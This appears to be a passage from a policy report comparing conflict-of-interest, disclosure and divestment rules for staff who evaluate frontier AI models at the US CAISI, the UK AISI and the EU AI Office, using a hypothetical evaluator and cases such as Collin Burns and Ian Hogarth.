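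Breaking this rule is not a crime, and the rule is more flexible than section 208. The agency can authorise the work if the government's interest in having this person do it outweighs the concern about appearances. It may consider how much discretion the person would have, how sensitive the work is and how hard it would be to find somebody else, but not the person's reputation for honesty.

In one example, a new Securities and Exchange Commission employee used to work for a brokerage. The agency may be unable to let them investigate that firm for insider trading, but might let them review one of its routine filings. A pre-release test that involves a lot of discretion seems closer to the investigation than to the filing review. CAISI could reasonably let Ruth explain to colleagues how Lab A trains its models while keeping her out of the testing and the report, though she would probably need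 authorisation even to give that advice.

The one-year rule does not apply to general benchmarks or standards, because they involve no specific company. It also expires even if Ruth is still just as fond of her former colleagues. Officials who worry about a friendship can ask for a ruling under the same procedure, as the jet engine tester in the earlier example might, but it is up to them to raise it.

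Under section 2635.503, an official who receives a "covered payment" from a former employer must stay out of matters involving that employer for a longer period, two years from receiving the payment. A payment is covered if it is worth more than $10,000, the employer decided on it after learning about the government job, and it did not come from an established programme open to other leavers on equal terms. The Federal Register's *Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees* (2024) replaced the earlier term "extraordinary payment" with "covered payment".

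A lab would most likely make such a payment in shares. If Lab A had let Ruth keep $400,000 of her unvested grants because she was going into government, she would have had to stay out of its tests for two years, even after selling the shares. A written policy of letting everyone who enters public service keep unvested grants would not remove this restriction, because it would treat them better than people leaving for other jobs. Only the agency head or a delegate can waive the two years, and only if the payment was too small to make a reasonable person doubt the official's impartiality.

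Lab A also may not make up the difference between Ruth's old salary and her new one. Section 209 of the criminal code forbids anyone outside government to supplement a federal employee's salary as compensation for government work, and it applies to both the payer and the employee. Employees may stay in a former employer's genuine pension, profit-sharing or stock bonus plan, but section 208 still applies to the plan if it gives them a continuing interest in the lab's value.

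### Part-time advisers, secondees and contractors

A special government employee is someone an agency appoints with the expectation that they will work no more than 130 days in a year. The arrangement suits an academic, or a lab researcher who wants to advise the government without resigning. Section 208 applies to them, but the ban on outside salary supplements doesn't, so a researcher could draw a full salary from Lab A while advising CAISI. Lab A's financial interests would count as the researcher's own, so the researcher would need a waiver to work on tests of Lab A's models. The competitor example suggests that the researcher could work on tests of Lab B's models, though Lab B would surely dislike this.

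The main federal law on secondments, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows agencies to borrow staff from state governments, universities and some nonprofits. It does not cover ordinary companies, so a frontier lab could not use it to lend CAISI a tester. Section 208 applies to staff borrowed under the Act, and because they still work for the organisation that lent them, its interests count as theirs. A contractor's staff are generally not federal employees and fall outside section 208, so CAISI would have to write any limits on their shareholdings into the contract.

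Political appointees have sometimes faced stricter rules. Recent presidents asked them, but not career staff, to sign an ethics pledge, which among other things kept them out of matters involving a former employer for two years. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Appearances of Bias* (2020), a one-page guide for staff, gives the period as one year for career employees and two for political appointees. But that guide dates from Donald Trump's first term. When he returned to office in January 2025, Trump rescinded Joe Biden's version of the pledge, and he does not appear to have replaced it. If he hasn't, the ordinary one-year rule now applies to political appointees as well.

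### Ruth at CAISI

Suppose Ruth joins CAISI as a full-time employee the day after leaving Lab A, and her first assignment is to test Lab A's new model. She can't run the test, even if she sells her shares.

| Possible work | While she owns Lab A shares | After selling, in her first year | After selling, from her second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing Lab A's model | No | Only with authorisation | Yes |
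| Testing Lab B's model | No | No | No |
| Testing a third lab's model | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Writing a general scoring method | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Writing a safety standard for frontier labs | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

Her husband's job is the more lasting problem, because his equity in Lab B counts as hers and he will receive more of it for as long as he works there. That equity would probably also keep her from writing a standard for the whole industry, unless the couple's affected shares were publicly traded and within the limits.

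The regulations describe a similar case at the Food and Drug Administration, where an official's spouse works for a company seeking approval for an artificial limb. The spouse earns a salary but owns no shares, and approval wouldn't affect the salary or the job. Section 208 doesn't apply, but the official must still follow the procedure for appearances of bias. If Ruth's husband gave up all his equity and his pay didn't depend on the test, CAISI could authorise her to work on Lab B's model. She would need that authorisation for as long as he kept the job, not just for the first year.

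When Lab A offers her a job eighteen months later, the offer alone does not restrict her work. Replying with anything other than a refusal, or sending Lab A her résumé, counts as seeking employment under the ethics regulations, and she must then stop working on anything that would directly affect Lab A. If she files a public disclosure report, she must also give written notice within three business days of starting to negotiate. Separate limits apply after she leaves government.

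CAISI would therefore have an evaluator who could not work on models from two of the main labs for most of her first year, and from one of those labs for longer. It might still want her, but it would need to know about these restrictions before giving her an assignment.

### The removal of Collin Burns

Accounts differ on why Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, lasted only days at CAISI in April 2026.

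The Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's later summary of the Post's account, he was asked to resign. The administration was then in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) called that step unprecedented and said the government usually reserves the label for foreign adversaries.

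The Commerce Department gave a blander explanation. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. On this account, Burns was still going through the joining process when the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. Mitchell first wrote that Burns would leave CAISI and later corrected the story.

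Others describe him as having held the job. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the director as "hired and then fired within days". In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote that the administration had ousted Burns four days into his tenure and that many people blamed its hostility to Anthropic. He asked the department for its specific justification for removing Burns. The disagreement over whether Burns had started may be partly about wording, since someone in their first week is often still joining.

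The stated reason, moving "in a different direction", is compatible with the Post's report because it doesn't specify what was wrong with the old direction. The department praised Fall's scientific leadership when it announced his appointment. When he resigned in July, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. If so, the department replaced its chosen director with a temporary one, which makes it less likely that it had simply found a better candidate. The Post's account seems more plausible, though it hasn't been officially confirmed.

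Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, said that Burns had given up Anthropic stock to take the post. Ball did not say how much the stock was worth, or whether Burns sold shares he owned or lost unvested ones by resigning. If Burns had no shares left, section 208 would not have kept him from overseeing tests of Anthropic's models, unless some other financial tie remained.

A director fresh from Anthropic would still have needed authorisation to oversee tests of its models during his first year, or would have had to leave them to a deputy. At an agency with so few labs to test, an ethics official might have found that hard to manage. But the regulations usually address such conflicts through recusal, authorisation or an order to sell, and none of these accounts mentions an ethics official finding that those remedies would fail.

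An ethics objection to recent lab employment would apply to a recruit from any lab. According to the Post, the objection was to Anthropic in particular, at a time when the administration was fighting the company. That is a political decision about whom to trust with the job, and a president may have wide freedom to make it. Disclosure and divestment don't protect a recruit against it. Someone who sold 36,000 Anthropic shares in the April tender offer to take a government job would have missed a further gain of about $2m by the November listing, and would not have got the shares back if the job lasted only four days.

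## What must a UK evaluator sell, disclose or stay out of?

Britain has no equivalent of section 208. An AISI evaluator's line manager usually decides whether the evaluator's lab shares are a problem and what to do about them. An evaluator who hides an interest risks disciplinary action, but not prosecution for the conflict itself.

### Where the British rules come from

The Civil Service Code, which rests on a 2010 Act of Parliament, requires officials to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Those values are too general to settle whether an official may own a particular share. Section 4.3 of the Civil Service Management Code adds standards of propriety, which each department writes into its own staff handbook. These handbooks are part of civil servants' terms of employment, according to a ministerial answer republished by Parallel Parliament.

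Most of the practical detail is in *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*, guidance that the Cabinet Office first issued in June 2022, the year after the finance company Greensill Capital collapsed. Bill Crothers, the government's chief commercial officer, had taken a part-time job with Greensill in 2015 while still a civil servant, with the Cabinet Office's approval. In a letter to MPs, *Management of Outside Interests in the Civil Service* (Cabinet Office, 2021), the cabinet secretary said the issues were "of acute concern". In a survey for the National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), 71% of public bodies said they had changed their systems in response to the 2022 guidance.

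### What an evaluator must declare

The guidance applies to civil servants of every grade, including those on fixed-term contracts. Recruits must declare any relevant outside interest before the department offers them a job. After that, they must declare new interests as they arise and repeat the process whenever they change roles.

Shares are relevant if the official's team or directorate, or in some cases the whole department, has an interest in the company. The guidance sets no minimum value and treats private and listed shares alike. A recruit with $500 of OpenAI stock should declare it, and their manager can then decide it doesn't matter. At CAISI, the same holding could keep an evaluator out of OpenAI tests until they sold it or got a waiver.

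The definition of a financial interest also covers officials who could use their position to stop somebody else from gaining. That seems to include an official who owns Anthropic shares and tests an OpenAI model, a case that American law largely does not cover.

Officials must also consider the interests of close family and close friends that they can reasonably be expected to know about. Family includes parents, siblings and adult children, whose shares do not count under section 208. Previous jobs and close working relationships count too, particularly in an official's first years in the civil service. The final category is anything else that people might reasonably see as relevant. This should include a promise never to criticise a former employer, which the American forms do not always cover.

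UK officials judge which interests are relevant enough to declare. The guidance encourages them to declare an interest when in doubt, whereas an American filer has to list most of their investments whether or not they think them relevant. An evaluator who has forgotten that their venture fund owns part of a lab is therefore more likely to leave the fund out of a British declaration than an American one.

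### Who decides on the remedy

The line manager first decides whether a declared interest creates a conflict and, if so, what kind. The conflict is "actual" if an existing interest creates a risk to the official's judgement, "potential" if an interest could affect their judgement in future, and "perceived" if a reasonable person could think there was a conflict.

The department has to remove an actual conflict by changing the official's duties, recusing them from decisions, or having them sell the holding or give up the outside role. If the conflict is only potential or perceived, the official may carry on with safeguards, such as closer monitoring or telling the other people involved about the interest.

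The boundary between an actual and a perceived conflict is vague. Suppose an evaluator owns £5,000 of shares in a lab and is about to test its model. One manager could call this an actual conflict and give the test to someone else. Another could reason that a 1% fall in the share price would cost the evaluator only £50, call the conflict perceived, and ask a colleague to check the results. Both decisions seem defensible under the guidance.

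The manager also needs to get the test finished, and so has a reason to understate a conflict if few people can do the work. The guidance recommends that a second colleague check the decision, and that managers imagine defending it in public or explaining it to a judge. Difficult cases can go to a senior official, usually the human resources director, and ultimately to the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. The department's decision is final.

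### What the public can see

Managers must record their decisions, but departments publish very little of this, and what they publish depends on the official's grade. The Senior Civil Service consists of deputy directors and everyone above them.

| Official | What the department publishes each year |
|---|---|
| Permanent secretary, and senior civil servants on the department's board | Relevant interests and paid outside jobs |
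| Other senior civil servants | Paid outside jobs |
| Everyone else | Nothing |

Shareholdings therefore stay private for most members of the Senior Civil Service and for everyone below them. Senior civil servants must confirm every year that their declarations are up to date, even if they have nothing to declare. The department's audit and risk committee examines the results. The department can also withhold an outside job from publication for security reasons.

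### Managerial discretion and criminal law

An official who fails to declare a relevant interest may be disciplined by their employer and, in a serious case, dismissed. An evaluator who tests a lab's model while secretly keeping shares in the lab would normally face no other penalty. But insider dealing is a crime, so an evaluator who trades on a secret test result could go to prison.

The British approach can deal with more of the ties that might bias an evaluator. A criminal offence needs fairly precise limits, and section 208 leaves out friends, most interests in competitors and much of the work on general benchmarks. A British manager can consider all of these, and can also ignore a trivial holding without asking anyone for a waiver.

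The disadvantage is that two managers can treat the same holding differently, and outsiders usually can't find out. American waivers have to meet a legal standard, and the public can ask for copies. A criminal law can also protect junior staff from pressure, because an American evaluator who is told to run a test despite a conflict of interest can reply that it would be a crime. A British evaluator has to persuade the manager or appeal to someone more senior. Managers also sometimes approve things they shouldn't, as in the Greensill case, where Crothers had permission for his second job.

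### AISI's rules for its own staff

AISI does not appear to have published a policy on staff shareholdings or figures on how many of its evaluators own shares in labs. The nearest thing is a letter to a House of Lords committee in which Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, wrote that the taskforce that later became AISI followed the same conflict-of-interest procedures as the rest of the department (Munby, 2023). If that is still true, people who test unreleased frontier models follow the same policy as colleagues whose work has nothing to do with the labs.

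AISI's job adverts add little about what recruits must sell or disclose. In September 2026 it was recruiting for the team that tries to get past the safeguards on frontier models. The advert, *Misuse Red Team*, refers applicants to the Civil Service Code and describes the security checks, but it doesn't mention shares or conflicts of interest, though it says recruits may work with outside teams from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI may well raise conflicts with successful candidates later, but someone with millions of dollars in lab shares would probably want to know before applying whether they'll have to sell.

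The advert's pay scales also suggest that publishing interests by grade misses the staff whose interests matter most. A researcher can earn up to £145,000, of which £74,605 is base salary and the rest a technical allowance. An older advert, the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, offered between £81,000 and £117,800. AISI's best-paid researchers can therefore earn more than a deputy director, but they probably rank below the Senior Civil Service. If so, the department publishes nothing about their interests.

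AISI could choose to publish more, such as a conflict-of-interest declaration for whoever signs off its tests. Sovereign AI, the government's fund for investing in British AI companies, published one for its managing partner, a civil service appointee, in the *Conflicts of interest declaration and appointment process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). Publishing every junior tester's savings would be harder to justify and might help people find evaluators to bribe.

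Little is public about the financial interests of even AISI's most senior staff. Jade Leung, who according to AISI used to lead OpenAI's governance team, stepped down as AISI's chief technology officer in September 2026 to become its vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), mentions her new part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution but not her financial interests, though she may have no relevant ones.

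### Ian Hogarth's agreement

The exception is Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, who as an appointee had to declare his interests under the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies. The same code covered Matt Clifford, who resigned as chair of the research agency ARIA in September 2026 after taking a role at Anthropic, as the science minister McDonald (2026) told a Commons committee.

Hogarth's agreement with DSIT's permanent secretary took effect when he was appointed in June 2023. That October, Munby told the Lords committee that the signed document was commercially sensitive and would stay private. DSIT later described the agreement's main terms in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

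Under the first term, Hogarth could not hold investments directly related to the institute's work. This covered four companies: Anthropic; Conjecture, a London AI safety company; Lakera, which sells security software for AI systems; and Stability AI, best known for its image generator. He divested from the first three. He also gave up a stake in Faculty, a British AI consultancy, although the department considered it out of scope.

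Hogarth sold his shares at a price calculated from their value when he became chair, rather than at the market price, so he gained nothing from any later rise. This works well for private shares, which take a long time to sell. An ordinary seller who waits six months for a buyer still benefits if the company does well in the meantime. The declaration does not identify the buyers or explain who received the difference between the sale price and the market price.

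For Stability AI, the declaration states only that Hogarth "will receive no personal financial gain" from his shareholding. He may therefore have kept legal ownership of the shares and promised the proceeds to somebody else. Giving up any personal gain removes most of the financial motive, but the public cannot check the details.

Hogarth missed out on at least $10m in later gains by selling his Anthropic shares, according to an estimate by The Times relayed in HuffPost Greece's *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic και έχασε τουλάχιστον 10 εκατ. δολάρια*. He said that neither he nor the British public would have accepted someone in his position owning shares in a big AI company. The stake need not have been large. If new share issues cut early investors' percentage of Anthropic by between half and four-fifths, a stake worth roughly $54,000 to $135,000 in 2023 would have gained $10m by the November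 2026 listing.

The second term of the agreement bars Hogarth from procurement decisions involving companies in which he has a financial interest. The third forbids him to share non-public information from his government role with his outside interests.

That last promise matters because Hogarth is still a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm that invests in young European technology companies. The agreement allowed him to continue his normal work there, but he recuses himself from Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope. He also agreed to avoid direct economic interests in those companies, with an exception for collective funds in which he is a minority passive investor.

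### What the agreement leaves out

How the rules apply depends heavily on what counts as AISI's scope. Hogarth declared other investments that the department judged to be outside that scope, and the declaration does not list them all. The same is true of his wife's investments. His directorships include Oriole Networks, which makes networking equipment for AI data centres. AISI doesn't test such equipment, but a government decision to slow AI development could hurt the company. The department could reasonably consider that effect too remote to matter, but outsiders can't check its reasoning on holdings it hasn't named.

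Hogarth's recusal from procurement would still let him take part in decisions about testing a model. To prevent conflicts of interest in those decisions, the agreement relies on his having no financial interest in the companies within scope. This works if the department updates the scope as AISI takes on new work, and Munby promised regular checks.

An agreement about investments also can't remove hopes for future business. A venture capitalist may want a lab to hire from, invest in or buy one of their companies. The chair's job at Plural makes this concern more plausible than it would be for a chair with no other job, though there is no evidence that it has affected AISI's findings.

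The public record is also out of date. The department last updated the declaration in February 2025, and the term as chair it lists ended on 9 December 2025. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* still described Hogarth as chair in July 2026. No later declaration appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the same agreement still applies.

### Which department is responsible now

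DSIT made the agreement with Hogarth, but the Cabinet Office has been responsible for AISI since DSIT was abolished, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The core of the Cabinet Office is now part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

The general guidance still applies to AISI's civil servants, but the Cabinet Office is now responsible for the internal policy and the final decision in a dispute. Paid outside jobs held by AISI's senior civil servants should now appear in the Cabinet Office's *SCS Declaration of Paid Outside Employment*, and board members' relevant interests should appear in its annual report.

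AISI may also have lost access to outside advice on contentious cases. When a department can't settle such a case, its permanent secretary may ask the Cabinet Office for advice. DSIT could get another department's view this way, but the Cabinet Office would be consulting its own staff.

### Ruth at AISI

Suppose Ruth joins AISI straight from Lab A on the top researcher salary of £145,000, or about $195,000. She holds $3m of Lab A shares, worth about fifteen years of that salary. Before getting an offer, she would have to declare the shares, her three years at Lab A, her close friends there, and her husband's job and equity at Lab B.

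| Ruth's situation | At CAISI | At AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing Lab A's model while she owns its shares | A crime without a waiver | Almost certainly an actual conflict, so she must sell or stay out |
| Testing Lab A's model soon after selling | Needs authorisation in the first year | Her manager decides, with no fixed period |
| Testing Lab B's model while her husband owns its shares | A crime without a waiver | Probably an actual conflict |
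| Testing a third lab's model while she owns Lab A shares | Probably allowed | Her manager may treat the rivalry as a conflict |
| Writing a general scoring method | Probably allowed | Her manager decides, perhaps with a second reviewer |

Selling the shares would not be enough to clear her for her first assignment, Lab A's new model. Her manager would still have to consider her recent job and her friends on the team that built the model. The guidance would seem to allow either of two approaches, so a cautious manager might keep her off Lab A's models for a year or two, while a short-staffed one might let her start at once with a colleague checking her work.

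She might also be unable to sell quickly. The guidance sets no deadline, but the department still has to remove an actual conflict, so Ruth would have to stay out of Lab A tests until she sold. An agreement like Hogarth's could fix the value of her shares at $3m on her first day. If she later sold them for $4m, she would give up the extra $1m. But if she sold them for only $2m, somebody would have to pay her the missing $1m. Otherwise she would still lose money when Lab A did badly, and so have a reason to want its model to pass.

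Selling would cost her more in Britain than in the United States, because Britain has no equivalent of the US certificate of divestiture, which postpones the tax on a sale. An ordinary UK taxpayer with her $2.8m gain would owe about $672,000 at 24%, the top rate on gains from shares in 2025.

Her husband's job and equity at Lab B are a problem in both countries. AISI has no power over his shares, so the realistic remedy is not to let Ruth work on Lab B's models. If he gave up his equity, her manager could decide that his salary created only a perceived conflict and let her work on them with safeguards.

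When Lab A offers her a job eighteen months later, she should tell her manager as soon as she becomes interested. The guidance has no separate category for job offers, but an offer from a lab whose models she tests is plainly relevant to her work. Her manager could then take her off Lab A's models while she decides, and the Business Appointment Rules would apply if she accepted.

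## What must an EU evaluator sell, disclose or stay out of?

EU law comes closer than American or British law to explicitly requiring an evaluator to sell a stake. European Commission staff may not keep a stake in a company the Commission supervises if it is large enough to threaten their independence. The law doesn't specify how large that is, and the rule doesn't cover the outside experts and consultancies that can do much of the AI Office's evaluation work.

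### Why the stakes rose in August 2026

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to fine companies and withdraw models didn't begin until a year later.

Suppose a lab has a turnover of $50bn and investors value it at $1.5tn. The largest possible fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5bn, or a thousandth of the lab's value. An evaluator with $3m of the lab's shares might lose about $3,000 from that fine, but could lose far more if the lab were ordered to withdraw the model.

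The lab can also challenge the fine in the EU's courts by arguing that the evaluation behind it wasn't impartial. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people and companies a right to impartial treatment by EU institutions. In 2019 the Court of Justice relied on that right when it set aside restrictions the Commission had put on a hormone cream made by the German company August Wolff. The lead expert on the EU's medicines committee worked for the German regulator, which was in a legal dispute with the company over the product. The Court did not need proof that the expert was biased, because the company had legitimate grounds for doubt. A lab facing a billion-dollar fine could use an evaluator's undeclared shares to make the same argument.

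### The check before recruitment

The Staff Regulations of the European Union (2025) define an official as someone appointed to an established post. Many technical specialists instead have fixed-term contracts as temporary or contract agents. The EU's separate conditions of employment give them the same ethical duties as officials, through Article 11 for temporary agents and Article 81 for contract agents.

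Under Article 11 of the Staff Regulations, candidates must report any actual or potential conflict of interest on a special form before the Commission hires them. The appointing authority, in practice a senior official with delegated powers, has to examine the candidate's interests and address any conflict in a reasoned opinion. It can then hire the candidate, with or without restrictions, or turn them down.

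The regulations don't define a conflict of interest, as the staff union Renouveau & Démocratie's *THE OFFICI@L Legal newsletter 107* (2026) points out. The appointing authority must therefore judge whether an interest could impair the candidate's independence.

### When staff have to sell

Article 11a is a recusal rule, much like those in the United States and Britain. It forbids staff to deal with a matter in which they have a direct or indirect personal interest, particularly a family or financial one, that could impair their independence. Anyone assigned such a matter must report the interest immediately, and the appointing authority can give the work to someone else or take any other suitable measure.

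Under the same article, staff may "neither keep nor acquire" an interest in a company that is under their institution's authority or has dealings with it, if the kind or size of that interest might impair their independence at work. The AI Act puts frontier labs under the Commission's authority, so an evaluator with a large stake in one has to sell it rather than just declare it.

It is much less clear what an evaluator must do about a small stake. A few Anthropic shares inside a pension fund would surely be acceptable, but the Commission could reasonably accept or object to €5,000 of shares in a lab whose models the evaluator tests. In American law, the $15,000 exemption for publicly traded shares would settle that case. The European rule has no threshold and treats private and listed shares alike.

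An evaluator who tests models from a handful of competing labs has a weak argument that they can keep their shares if they stay out of the relevant tests. Because the rule is about independence in the performance of their duties, the same argument could work for a translator or a budget officer.

According to the European Commission's *Staff and ethics*, staff must tell their institution when a personal interest arises that might impair their independence. They don't have to list all their investments, so, as in Britain, an evaluator who wrongly thinks a holding is harmless may never mention it.

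The Staff Regulations set no deadline for a sale, offer no tax relief, and make no special provision for shares under a lock-up. An evaluator who can't sell yet would be sensible to report the problem and stay away from the affected work. Breaking the rules can lead to disciplinary action, from a written warning to dismissal, but EU law has no crime like the one in section 208.

### Outside work and a spouse's job

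Article 12b requires staff to get permission before taking on any outside activity, paid or unpaid. A Commission decision, which has applied since 1 September 2018 according to the European Commission's *FAQs outside activities and assignments*, sets the detailed rules, including a limit of €10,000 a year on net pay from such work. An evaluator would need permission to advise a start-up at weekends, for example. Owning shares isn't normally an outside activity, so Article 12b adds little to the rules on investments.

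In one case described in Renouveau & Démocratie's *OFFICI@L Legal Newsletter 106* (2026), a contract agent described a commercial business as a hobby, and the Commission found a breach of these rules. Staff must still ask permission to work elsewhere during unpaid leave, and the Commission can't approve work that involves lobbying the institution or is likely to create even a potential conflict of interest. An evaluator therefore couldn't take a year of unpaid leave to work at a lab and then return to testing its models, unless the Commission concluded that this posed no conflict.

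Under Article 13, staff must report a spouse's paid job. If the job is incompatible with their own and they can't promise that the spouse will give it up within a set time, the appointing authority decides whether they stay in their post or move to another. American and British rules can also keep an evaluator off work involving a spouse's employer, but the European rule explicitly allows the Commission to move the evaluator to another post.

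### Experts on loan from national governments

A seconded national expert works at the Commission for a limited time while still employed by another organisation, usually a national administration. A 2008 Commission decision governs these secondments. It also lets some universities and non-profit research bodies lend staff, but not ordinary companies, so a frontier lab can't use this route to place a tester in the AI Office.

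A national expert seconded to the Commission must normally have worked for their home employer for at least a year. This stops someone from leaving a lab, joining a ministry and being seconded to Brussels soon after. During the secondment, the expert must act only in the Commission's interests and, like permanent staff, needs permission for outside work. The expert, the home employer and the Commission all have a duty to avoid conflicts of interest, and the Commission can end the secondment.

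These rules put more weight on loyalty than on share ownership, which makes sense for someone whose employer at home still pays their salary. A French official who tests a model from Mistral, a French AI company, may own no shares in it and still know which result the French government would prefer.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act also created a scientific panel, whose members advise the AI Office and help develop its evaluation methods. They can send the Office a formal warning about a dangerous model, called a qualified alert. The European Commission announced the first 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists them all, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Most work in academia. At least two, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI.

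Article 68 of the Act requires members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), this means a member may not be employed by a provider, or have a contractual relationship with one that could affect their independence, at any time during the two-year term.

Without that last condition, the test would disqualify anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) left the condition out and required candidates to have no contract with a provider, though presumably nobody enforced this against subscribers.

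The wording matters more for former lab employees. Unexercised share options are a contract with the lab, and so is a promise never to criticise it, which plainly could affect what an expert writes. Ordinary shares fit the test less well, because owning them doesn't make someone an employee and arguably doesn't create a contract with the company. A narrow reading would exclude an expert with a small consulting contract at a lab but admit one with $3m of its shares.

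The declaration of interests fills part of this gap. Applicants must report any current investment in a company with an interest in the panel's field if the investment is worth more than €10,000 or carries at least 5% of the votes. They must also report relevant jobs, consultancies, research funding and expert testimony from the past five years, as well as patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work could affect. The form also covers the interests of a spouse, children and parents, and anything else that could undermine the applicant's independence.

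Employees of an evaluation company that labs pay to test their models may have no contract with a lab themselves. The independence test doesn't clearly exclude them, but they have to declare the labs' money if it supports the company's research.

The AI Office reviews the answers. If it finds a conflict, it can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as keeping them out of certain meetings, drafts and votes. The call for applicants doesn't mention ordering anyone to sell, though an applicant could sell to avoid rejection. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss those who break the rules.

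The Commission publishes panel members' declarations and CVs, but takes technical steps to keep the declarations out of search engines. The public can still learn more about panel members' interests than about those of testers at AISI or the AI Office. But the form has no column for the value of a holding, so a reader may not be able to tell whether a member holds €11,000 or €3m of shares.

Outsiders also can't easily judge whether the AI Office treats similar conflicts alike. For outside experts who assess European Defence Fund projects, the Commission keeps a structured record of its rulings on conflicts and agreed to ask experts for the reasons behind them, according to a letter by the European Ombudsman, Anjinho (2025). A similar record for the panel would help the AI Office be consistent, even if the record stayed confidential.

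The panel's voting rules limit what one conflicted member can do. A qualified alert needs a simple majority, or at least 31 of the 60 members. The member in charge of a task needs support from a third of the panel, or 20 members, to get the Commission to demand information from a lab. Voting is a weaker safeguard during drafting, because the Commission can give that work to one lead author and two contributors.

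### Independent experts for a formal evaluation

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They don't have to be on the panel, but they must meet its criteria for expertise and independence. An employee of one lab therefore can't evaluate a competitor's model under this article.

The Act requires panel members to publish a declaration of interests. It doesn't clearly require the same of experts the Commission appoints from outside the panel, even though they might help decide whether a company pays a fine. The Commission can set more detailed terms for these experts in a separate act, which could require them to publish the same declaration.

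If a panel member takes on an evaluation, the Commission must check whether it could compromise a task they are already doing for the panel. Suppose a member is writing advice on whether a model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission then appoints them to test that model. If the Commission sees a problem, it must give the advisory task to somebody else. The implementing regulation has no matching rule for taking the member off the evaluation, although an expert who has already called a model dangerous may be reluctant to find otherwise.

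### Consultancies

The Commission also buys evaluation work from companies. The EU's Financial Regulation, which governs its spending, bars the Commission from awarding a contract to a bidder whose conflicting interests may harm the work. Under the Commission's standard service contract, the contractor must also prevent conflicts, report any that arise and pass these duties on to its staff. The Staff Regulations don't cover these employees, so a tester at a consultancy could own lab shares until the consultancy or the Commission objected.

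The AI Office has already faced a complaint about a contract of this type. It hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. They objected that Wavestone was helping French companies deploy Microsoft's Copilot and had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services.

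Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the campaigners had already raised their concerns with the Commission and said it had not replied. No finding on their complaint appears to be public. Anjinho listed three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration when she presented her annual report for 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None concerned the consultancies' conflicts.

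ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that the AI Office has since chosen Wavestone for evaluation work, in a consortium with Capgemini and the French public testing laboratory LNE. Capgemini will develop tools for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and conduct technical assessments on demand.

A consultancy that earns money by installing Microsoft's AI products has an indirect interest in the results of tests on OpenAI's models, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. The contract may well exclude Wavestone from such tests, but if it doesn't, the conflict would be at least as serious as many that would bar an individual evaluator from the work.

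Earlier cases suggest that a complaint can at least partly succeed. In 2020 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had not adequately considered the conflict of interest when it hired the investment company BlackRock to study sustainable banking rules, and called on it to update its procurement guidelines (Keating, *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*). In a later case about a study of merger policy, the Commission ended a consultancy's contract during the inquiry because people might see the results as biased (European Ombudsman, 2023).

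The Ombudsman can't cancel a contract, so these outcomes depend on the Commission's cooperation. The European Court of Auditors found in 2022 that the Commission's guidance did not sufficiently cover risks from consultancies' affiliates and other activities, according to Lider's *Europska komisija povećala potrošnju na konzultante za 400 posto*, a Croatian account of a Financial Times investigation. Intellera's link to Accenture is a risk of that kind.

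### The dispute over the AI envoy

The best-known European case about AI and conflicts of interest involves Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, who doesn't test models. In June 2026 the European Commission made him its special envoy for industrial AI, and he will serve as an unpaid special adviser until 31 March 2027. The Commission says in *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* that it assessed him thoroughly beforehand. Special advisers are also not officials, but Articles 11 and 11a still apply to them.

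Snabe agreed to suspend his roles on several boards, including those at Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). He kept the chairmanship of Siemens, which had lobbied to narrow the AI Act. The Commission didn't regard this as a conflict of interest. A spokesman told Euronews, in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026), that Snabe's advisory role was about innovation, the "other side" of regulation.

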